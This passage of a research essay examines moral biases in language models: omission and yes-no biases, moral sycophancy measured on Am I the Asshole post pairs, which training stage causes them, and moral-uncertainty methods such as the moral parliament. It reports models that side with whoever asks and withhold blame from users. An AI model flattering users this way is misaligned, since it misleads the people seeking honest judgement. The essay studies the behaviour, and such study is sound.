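The yes-no bias is especially hard to explain as copying from raters. If raters' own verdicts don't depend on whether a question asks about leaving or staying, the verdicts of a model that learned from them would not either. Approval training could still produce the bias indirectly. Raters may like cautious advice, and developers reward models for refusing dangerous requests. The cautious answer is often "no", so a model could learn to favour the word even where it means acting. This is a conjecture, and the bias may have little to do with ethics. *Acquiescence Bias in Large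 Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that models leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

A preference for "no" can also combine several effects, which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates into stance, position, word and verdict. For example, a model might favour whichever option comes last, and "no" usually comes after "yes". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices are highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements, based on a single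 format, could not be upheld. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues' omission result because it holds across opposite wordings.

Their yes-no result is less uniform across models. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, named GPT-4o as an exception in the second study, and the published abstract attributes the bias to "most" models. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the results don't measure how strongly current models favour inaction. Researchers have measured moral sycophancy in models from 2026.

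### Siding with whoever asks

Moral sycophancy means siding with whichever party to a moral conflict is asking. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Myra Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, measures it with pairs of posts from the forum Am I the Asshole. In each pair, one post is by a person whom the forum's users cleared of blame, and the other retells the dispute from the opposing side. In one pair, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go. The model has to say whether each person is at fault, without explaining. If it clears both, its answers count as morally sycophantic.

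Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 such pairs to four models through both APIs and public websites. On the websites, they submitted each post three times. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
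| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Most research on sycophancy uses programming interfaces, so it may understate what the public encounters. Companies often add instructions, safety filters or memory features to their websites, and Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the differences between the websites and the programming interfaces. But if both run the same model, something outside the model's training must cause the gap. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. This is speculative, since the same company offers both versions.

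Clearing both sides is not always a contradiction, because the two accounts can differ. The mother's post describes a "much-needed" night out with coworkers, but her child describes it differently. A fair-minded person who read only one account at a time might excuse each of them. In real use, too, the model seldom receives the other side's account.

Inconsistency alone can also produce a high score. A model that tossed a coin for every post would clear both sides in 25 per cent of pairs and condemn both in 25 per cent. A rate of 20 per cent therefore shows a tendency to side with the user only if the model condemns both sides much less often. The websites' answers were not coin tosses, because 91 per cent of pairs received the same classification all three times, compared with an expected 44 per cent for coin tosses. But a model that was lenient towards everyone, regardless of who was asking,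 would also be consistent and score highly.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the forum, presenting each post first as the story of an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. For the first presentation, they took each model's majority verdict across five versions of the instruction. Llama 3.3 blamed the narrator in 175 posts but withheld that judgement from the user in 81 of them, or 46 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 28 per cent. Models rarely blamed the user when they had not blamed the narrator.

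Six of the seven models had blamed the narrator in a large majority of posts, so general leniency does not explain these results. However, the models were explicitly asked to evaluate the narrator, but not when the post came from the user. Some may have withheld criticism because nobody had explicitly asked for it. A better control would make the same request in both conditions. The effect of emotional context is easier to interpret, because only the information about the user's mood changes. When Li and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's recent feelings, its sycophancy rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Across models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects, and the models often avoided a verdict instead of openly approving.

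ELEPHANT's other three measures cover emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. They are less reliable because they depend on a language model as judge. In a sample of 100 replies that Klem and Peters checked, GPT-4o labelled 53 per cent as accepting the user's framing, while two human judges labelled 31 and 36 per cent that way. The measure of clearing both sides needs no judge, because a program can read the verdicts directly.

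### Which stage of training is responsible

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, the chat version, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases, but the others did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune models to be chatbots. Maier told Dolan that relying on people's ratings of a model's responses is "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases".

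The comparison with Centaur suggests that fine-tuning on human data does not produce these biases by itself, and that how people behave in experiments differs from what they want from a chatbot. But all three versions belong to one family of models, and a model that has only learned to predict text may answer so erratically that a bias is hard to see. More importantly, Meta made the chat version using both example answers and preference data, so we can't tell from this study which of them caused the biases.

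Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and follow it with preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two stages by testing three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often it adopts the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. They averaged the validation, indirectness and framing scores from the third benchmark, ELEPHANT, and left out the pairs that test moral sycophancy.

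| Benchmark | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
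| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92 per cent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

The 92 per cent figure slightly exaggerates the role of supervised fine-tuning because it measures from zero, whereas a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 on the opinion benchmark. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above 50 after supervised fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training. Measured from 50, the model after supervised fine-tuning had 83 per cent of the lean it had after preference training.

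Yang and colleagues have good evidence against the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. Sycophancy can also rise without preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion benchmark, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If those rewards came from external checks, external checks on some tasks don't prevent sycophancy on others.

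The results don't contradict the mathematics of amplification, which predicts that sycophancy will rise only when sycophantic answers earn higher rewards, and only slightly when nearly all answers are already sycophantic. Yang and colleagues did not test omission bias. The models they tested have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may have gone through much more preference training.

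The results may not rule out human approval as a cause. Supervised fine-tuning is not approval training as defined here, because the model imitates answers it is given and nobody ranks the ones it produces. But somebody chose the answers it imitates, presumably ones they liked. Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had already undergone preference training. If those models had learned to flatter their raters, a new model could learn to flatter by imitating them, even if no rater ever saw its own answers.

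Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They averaged the differences in a model's internal activity between answers that agreed with a user and answers that didn't. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity made its answers more sycophantic, though the effect was small for OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated that direction. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

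This evidence is weaker than the benchmark results. The highest-scoring data contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. Within the preference data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, which suggests that the preferences did push towards sycophancy, even though the benchmarks show little effect. A Stanford collection of human preferences scored lower than either kind of training data. That is slight evidence against human taste as the source of the sycophancy, but it doesn't show where the fine-tuning answers came from. To test for the source, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on answers written by people and another on a preference-trained model's answers to the same questions, then compare the two copies' sycophancy.

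### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model can also favour values that its raters never expressed. It starts as a language model that has already learned associations from an enormous amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

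In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored answers to the same question differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across 54 variations of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "friends". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the models differ in what they value.

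The underlying language models already differed in this way before any fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more comparisons left a smaller gap, and training on about 100,000 largely removed it. The gap did not close for reward models built on a third family, Qwen. Two reward models by other developers still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

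More ratings help here, unlike in the vaccine example, because the bias comes from the text the reward model was trained on, not from the ratings. Ratings that favor neither freedom nor love can gradually override that bias, but only for values that affect the comparisons. A bias about a value that seldom matters in the preference data may persist however much data is collected.

This result shows that reward models trained on the same choices can rank values differently, so they can't all represent the raters accurately. It isn't evidence of a systematic bias in the sense used here, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. One-word answers are also very different from moral advice. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but the evidence doesn't show how much this difference between reward models affects a finished chatbot's verdict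 on, say, whether to leave a call to help a roommate.

### A driving agent trained on two people's ratings

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tested what happens when developers have a particular moral theory in mind but train on human ratings. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a collision and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They defined the correct utilitarian action as the one that harmed the fewest pedestrians. Raters compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these choices. This reward made up 70 per cent of the training signal.

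The agent trained with human ratings chose the stipulated action in 42.5 per cent of the 40 test scenarios. Without those ratings, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. According to Mbrice and colleagues, the raters had rewarded apparent heroism, and the agent learned to sacrifice itself where the utilitarian rule prescribed a different action. They also see signs of omission bias.

The study used only two raters, both from a college population and without training in ethics. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe these two people's preferences and may not generalise. The accuracy figures are hard to compare because one is a peak and can't be a share of 40 scenarios, which would be a multiple of 2.5 percentage points.

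The agent's choices also don't fit the explanation well. It did swerve right but never left, although always swerving left would have been correct in half of the scenarios. A taste for heroism or inaction gives no reason to prefer one side of the road. The pattern looks more like the result of a reward model that had learned too little from its data, and the researchers describe it as overfitting to noise in the ratings.

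Even if the raters did prefer heroism, this would not show that they were biased. They were asked which outcome was more ethical, and a person can reasonably think that a car should put its passengers at risk before pedestrians. The study is best read as illustrating that when developers want a system to follow a particular moral theory, ratings from people who don't hold that theory will pull the system away from it.

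### How strong the evidence is

Four claims about these biases often appear together, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The grades below are judgements based on the studies above.

| Claim | Omission bias | Yes-no bias | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have it | Strong for models from 2024 | Strong for most models from 2024 | Strong, including for models from 2026 |
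| They copied it from people | Mixed | Evidence points against | Unlikely for verdicts, plausible for what people approve of |
| It is larger than in people | Strong | Strong | Suggestive |
| Approval training caused it | Weak | Weak | Weak, with evidence against it as the main cause of related behaviour |

The claim about copying could mean that a model learns the verdicts people would give or that it learns the answers people like to receive, and these can differ. Forum users blamed the opposing party in each ELEPHANT pair, so a model that clears that party has not learned their verdict. It may still have learned that people rate agreeable answers highly, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. People's verdicts could be a source of omission bias in the traditional dilemmas, but hardly in the everyday ones, where the participants were almost evenly balanced.

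A bias that is larger in models than in people has not necessarily grown during training. To show that training enlarged it, researchers would have to measure the bias in the raters whose choices trained the model, and in the model before and after training. The participants in Cheung and colleagues' studies were members of the US public, and the model's raters may have been more or less inclined towards inaction than they were. For moral sycophancy, it would also help to know how often people clear both sides when they read the two accounts separately.

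The cause of the preference for inaction is the easiest question to make progress on. Researchers could give Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, in both wordings, to the open models that Yang and colleagues tested at each stage of training. If the preference is already strong after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage are the more likely source. If it appears only after preference training, that would be much better evidence that approval training is the cause than a comparison between a raw model and a finished chatbot.

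## How moral-uncertainty methods work

A model that recommends inaction almost every time behaves as though one side of the dispute over acts and omissions were correct. Philosophers have developed rules for people who accept that they might be wrong about such a dispute. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets, which would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows this, she may not know whether she is obliged to buy the nets.

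The rules use two kinds of number. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a moral theory, between 0 and 1, and their credences in rival theories add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option.

Suppose an AI system that handles a clinic's messages learns that a patient is hiding a serious infection from his partner. It can warn the partner, stay silent, or refer the case to a doctor. Under Theory 1, only the consequences matter. Theory 2 adds a strict duty of confidentiality, which referral compromises only slightly.

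| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the partner (act) | 10 | −10 |
| Stay silent (don't act) | 0 | 4 |
| Refer to a doctor | 7 | 3 |

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever the most credible theory recommends. Here that means warning the partner. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require comparing one theory's scores with another's.

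Its main weakness is that it depends on how we count theories. If Theory 1 is split into two versions that differ only on some remote question, with credence 0.3 each, Theory 2 becomes the most credible. The system then stays silent, although both versions of Theory 1 still favour warning the partner. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would treat two versions as one theory only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves people with tiny credences in many theories. In their example, Tracy has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worst off. Under the rule, she should follow utilitarianism even when the other 98 theories all forbid what it recommends.

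A variant, My Favourite Option, avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible. In the clinic case it still recommends warning the partner, which has a 60 per cent chance of being permissible. But neither version of the rule can recommend referral, because referral is not the best option on either theory. Referral is nearly the best on Theory 2 and fairly good on Theory 1, while a mistaken warning would be a serious wrong. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case in which Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both views, so she can be certain it is wrong, but choosing it can still be sensible.

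### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

To take account of how much is at stake, we can multiply each theory's score for an option by our credence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i \, CW_i(a)$$

Here C_i is the credence in theory i and CW_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory. In the clinic:

- Warn: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
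- Stay silent: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Refer: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4

The system should therefore refer the case. It doesn't need exact credences to reach this answer, because referral is the best option whenever the credence in Theory 1 is between 0.125 and about 0.81.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend this rule when the theories' scores are comparable. They argue that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, where the standard approach is to maximise expected value. They think we can assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, because we can do the same for the thousandth digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is 7. They also imagine Sophie, who wonders whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant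 sense. She can't tell whether her uncertainty is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she would have to settle that before deciding what to eat, which would be odd.

### When scores on different theories are not comparable

The calculation assumes that a point on Theory 1 is worth the same as a point on Theory 2, which neither theory guarantees. If we multiply all of Theory 2's scores by 20, its ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. But the expected scores become −74 for warning, 32 for silence and 28.2 for referral, so the system should now stay silent. Silence scores highest with any multiplier above 10.5, and warning scores highest with any below about 0.35.

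A judgement on which two theories agree does not always give them a common unit of value. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Both theories agree that saving Annie and Betty, who are the same age and would each live nine more years, is twice as good as saving one of them. Suppose that a life's value is its length in years under utilitarianism and the square root of that length under prioritarianism. If Annie and Betty are 16, saving one of them is worth 9 units under utilitarianism and 1 under prioritarianism (√25 − √16). If they are 64, it is worth 9 and about 0.54. If we treat saving one of them as equally valuable under both theories, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

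Some theories provide only a ranking. Kant held that murder is worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone in need, but his theory probably doesn't determine which of the two gaps is larger. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues draw on voting theory, treating each theory's ranking as a vote weighted by the credence in that theory. They favour the Borda rule, under which an option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. In the clinic example, warning the partner scores 2 on Theory 1 and −2 on Theory 2, for a weighted total of 0.4. Referral totals 0 and silence −0.4, so the Borda rule recommends warning the partner at either scale.

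Many voting theorists prefer methods based on head-to-head contests, which elect any option that beats each of the others one-on-one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because, unlike the Borda rule, they can respond perversely to a change in credence. In one of their cases, a military commander choosing among four plans divides her credence among five theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a standard head-to-head method switches to a plan that this theory ranks lower than the previous winner.

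But the Borda rule discards information. In the clinic it ignores the fact that silence is only slightly better than referral on Theory 2, while warning is far worse. When theories do provide meaningful gaps but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues instead propose variance voting, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are) before taking the expectation. The standard deviations are about 4.19 for Theory 1 and 6.38 for Theory 2:

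| Option | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 2.39 | −1.57 | 0.80 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Refer | 1.67 | 0.47 | 1.19 |

Referral wins again. If Theory 2's scores are 20 times larger, so is their standard deviation, and the rescaled scores don't change.

Normalizing the theories' scores is meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence and nothing else. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on the choice, and the further its scores are from equal, the more influence it has. MacAskill and colleagues show that making this distance the same for every theory means giving every theory's scores the same standard deviation.

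An earlier proposal by Ted Lockhart gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. This favours theories that put almost everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a version of utilitarianism that can register benefits and harms to at most 10 billion people. If the two theories have the same range over all possible choices, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad under the ban as condemning 10 billion people to lives of agony is under utilitarianism. Even a credence of one in a hundred million in the ban would be enough to forbid the lie.

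Rescaling by the standard deviation has its own fault, because the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the clinic's system could also post the patient's test result on the internet, which scores −10 on Theory 1 and −100 on Theory 2. Both theories rank this last, but adding it raises Theory 2's standard deviation to about 43 and Theory 1's only to 7.7, so Theory 2's case against warning the partner counts for much less. Warning now scores 0.69 and referral 0.57, so the system warns the partner because of an option nobody would choose. One could instead calculate the standard deviation over all possible decisions, but someone would have to specify those decisions and how much each should count.

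### Theories that claim enormous stakes

If scores are comparable, a theory can dominate the calculation because its scores are very large. Suppose the credence in Theory 2 is only 0.01 but its scores are 1,000 times larger. Silence then gets 40, referral about 37 and warning −90, so a theory to which the system gives almost no credence determines what it does. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who gave this theory a very small credence might have to organise her whole life around it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

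One reply is that it isn't always a fault. People insure their houses against unlikely fires, and a small chance of doing something terrible is likewise a reason for caution. This is convincing for moderate stakes but less so when a theory's influence can grow without limit. Rescaling prevents that growth but discards the information about which theory has more at stake. Newberry and Ord point to a result by Nick Beckstead suggesting that any approach to uncertainty either takes reckless gambles on tiny probabilities, is too timid about large possible gains, or makes inconsistent choices across different sets of options.

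### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed another approach, in which you imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. When Bostrom (2009) first described this approach informally, he called it a kind of metaphor that "seems to get things roughly right".

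If the clinic's parliament has 100 members, 60 represent Theory 1. In an ordinary majority vote, they would have no reason to negotiate and would vote to warn the partner. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't discover this.

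Without a deal, the delegates would expect a 60 per cent chance of a warning and a 40 per cent chance of silence. That lottery has an expected score of 6 on Theory 1 and −4.4 on Theory 2. Referral scores 7 and 3, so both groups do better by agreeing to it. Multiplying Theory 2's scores by 20 changes −4.4 to −88 and 3 to 60, but referral is still better for both groups, so the delegates can agree without comparing a point on one theory with a point on the other.

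| Rule | Original scores | Theory 2's scores multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Warn | Warn |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Refer | Stay silent |
| Borda rule | Warn | Warn |
| Expected choiceworthiness after rescaling | Refer | Refer |
| Moral parliament | Refer, if the delegates make the deal above | The same |

The parliament can partly account for stakes if it considers several decisions together, because delegates can concede on matters less important to them and insist on others. In a single decision where warning and silence were the only options, delegates would have nothing to trade, and the 60 delegates would win however serious the objection under Theory 2.

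Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament finds compromises better than the expected-choiceworthiness rule, which tends to pick extreme options. This is less clear with the voting method they suggest. Suppose referral scored 5 on Theory 1 and −4 on Theory 2. A coin toss between warning and silence would score 5 and −3, so no credences or rescaling would give referral the highest expected choiceworthiness. But delegates who care about expected scores would reject referral for the same reason. They would choose it only if they disliked the risk of the coin toss or followed different rules.

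A more serious problem is that the parliament's preferences can be cyclic. If three theories have equal credence and rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Making decisions one at a time can then lead to a sequence of choices that is worse, by every theory's ranking, than another available sequence. Making all of life's decisions together would avoid this but is impossible.

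The parliament's rules are also vague. Newberry and Ord can say only that their main example would "most plausibly" end in agreement on a lentil curry, and they acknowledge that specifying the rules fully might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) draws on bargaining theory, the mathematical study of what parties with conflicting interests would agree to.

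### Agents trained to act under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned some of these ideas into training methods. Their agents faced versions of the trolley cases Switch and Push on a small grid, with X people in the trolley's path. In the simplest version, an agent could only divert the trolley or do nothing. In others, it could also push a large man onto the track, sometimes after lying to a guard, or set off a "doomsday" that harmed a great many people. A utilitarian theory counted all harms, while a deontological theory (one based on duties and prohibitions) counted only harms the agent caused.

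In Nash voting, the first method, a learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes. At each step the learners vote for or against the available actions, the votes are weighted by credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each learner tries to get the best result on its own theory over the whole episode, given what the others do. Variance voting, the second method, has no strategic voting. It estimates each action's long-term value under each theory, rescales the estimates using their variance, and weights them by credence. If there were only two actions and each decision were rescaled separately, every theory would have the same gap between the actions, and the action favored by more total credence would always win. Ecoffet and Lehman instead averaged the variance over the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when more than usual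 is at stake under that theory.

With Nash voting, the theory with more credence determined the agent's action in the simplest version of the trolley problem, regardless of how many people were on the track. Neither theory's learner had any reason to save votes, so both used all of them. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the learners saved some votes and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the number of people. Variance voting was sensitive to that number even in the simplest version.

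Another version of the trolley problem tested whether the methods would compromise. Pushing the man scored −1 on the utilitarian theory and −4 on the deontological one, diverting the trolley towards two people scored −2 and −1, and doing nothing scored −X and 0. Diverting the trolley was the natural compromise. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it, while variance voting chose it when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

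The doomsday option scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so an agent following either theory would never choose it. But under variance voting, it weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else because it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more. In many situations the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing, just as the option of posting the test result changed the clinic's decision. Nash voting did not have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman relate the trade-off to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no deterministic voting system can satisfy every requirement we would like, and they don't say which method is better overall.

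Nash voting was also hard to train because the learners often failed to settle into stable strategies. A more basic limitation is that the researchers wrote all the moral scores by hand. This takes minutes for a grid with a few possible outcomes, but nobody has a similar table of scores for the requests people send to a chatbot. Building one would require many of the moral judgements the method was supposed to handle.

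### Automated parliaments and credences that depend on context

Language models could in principle supply the scores. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a parliament with AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer, the others revise it in turn to suit their own theories, and all of them score the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins, so the last step maximizes expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale rather than holding a vote, as the name might suggest.

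The researchers tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates would negotiate sensible compromises. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples that people had scored on each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. Their squared errors totaled 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, respectively. When the same models had no examples and gave one score for all three theories, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. This comparison is a weak test because one score can't match three different ones, and the examples alone may have helped.

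Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. Its credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue people in immediate danger. But it can't reliably estimate how many lives the insulin would save, because it has little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the insulin option alone, to 0.13 or 0.2 depending on the formula. With the scores they assign, the robot rescues the patient, though it would have done so with the original credences too.

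Szabo and Modgil prove that, for a broad class of methods, using different credences for different options can lead the robot to choose one room even though every theory it considers favours the other. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't regard it as necessarily a flaw. It seems better to avoid this result, because the robot's doubt is about a factual question, how long the blockade will last. A utilitarian would account for that doubt when estimating how many lives the insulin would save, without becoming less confident in utilitarianism.

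### Where credences come from

All these rules require credences but don't provide a way to determine them. MacAskill and colleagues argue briefly that we should be fairly unsure of our moral views, but otherwise set aside the question of what credences to have.

The obvious source of credences in moral theories is argument. A person considers the case for each theory and decides how convincing it is, though another careful person may disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies on this kind of judgement. It asks Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework, but it doesn't assign credences to theories or prescribe a rule for combining them. Calibration is also hard to check in ethics, because there is no record of which moral theories turned out to be true. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check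 whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance.

Developers could instead survey experts. In a large 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third supported each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. But the share of philosophers who support a theory is not the probability that it is true, and the experiments on order and framing suggest that philosophers may share some errors of judgement.

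A third source is people's choices. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) used a statistical model of people's choices between policies to sort the population into a few groups with different moral preferences. They then used the size of each group as the AI system's credence in that group's preferences. This is practical, but it starts from the same kind of data as a reward model. If omission bias affected the choices, it will also affect the groups and their sizes.

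The philosopher Pamela Robinson distinguishes two responses to moral disagreement that are easy to confuse here. One is to seek a compromise between the parties, and the other is to treat their disagreement as evidence about what is right. Suppose a survey finds that 60 per cent of people side with Theory 1. In a compromise, Theory 1 should have a 0.6 share of the influence, and that figure is correct if the survey counted properly. As evidence, the same survey might justify a credence in Theory 1 well above or below 0.6, depending on how reliable people are on such questions and whether they share a bias. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a proxy for the proportion of people who support each theory, while MacAskill and colleagues treat them as degrees of belief, but the formulas work the same way under both interpretations.

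These methods also work the same way if the credences are wrong. Suppose that people in the clinic example would give Theory 1 a credence of 0.6 on reflection, but a shared reluctance to intervene leads the developer to estimate it at 0.1. The expected scores are then −8 for warning, 3.6 for silence and 3.4 for referral, so the system stays silent. Rescaling by the standard deviation would still produce a referral at a credence of 0.1, but not at 0.05. Neither calculation would reveal the developer's mistake, which limits how well these methods can detect drift.

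## Using moral uncertainty to look for drift, and what it misses

Moral-uncertainty methods can't correct the credences they start from, but they may help a developer notice that a system's verdicts are changing. Before training, she can record what several moral theories recommend, then compare the system's verdicts with that record afterwards. The table sets out four tests. An alarm in any of them is a reason to investigate, not proof that the system has gone wrong.

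| Test | Inputs | Alarm | A bias it catches | A bias it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament comparison | A set of cases, with theories, scores and credences fixed before training | The system departs from the parliament more often than before, or more often in one direction | Omission bias added by training | Omission bias already present in the credences |
| Credence tracking | Saved versions of the system and a record of the arguments it has met | Credence collapses onto one view without a new argument | A narrow majority among raters that turns into near-certainty | A bias already present in the first saved version |
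| Reward-model disagreement | Several reward models and a set of answers to score | The models' scores for an answer diverge | A value that one reward model inherited from pretraining | A bias that all the raters share |
| Irrelevant-feature test | Pairs of cases that differ only in a feature no credible theory counts | The verdict changes | Yes-no bias | Omission bias |

The parliament comparison and credence tracking are new. A search found no published trial of either, although researchers have tracked models' political opinions in a similar way. Versions of the other two tests are already in use.

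### Comparing verdicts with a parliament

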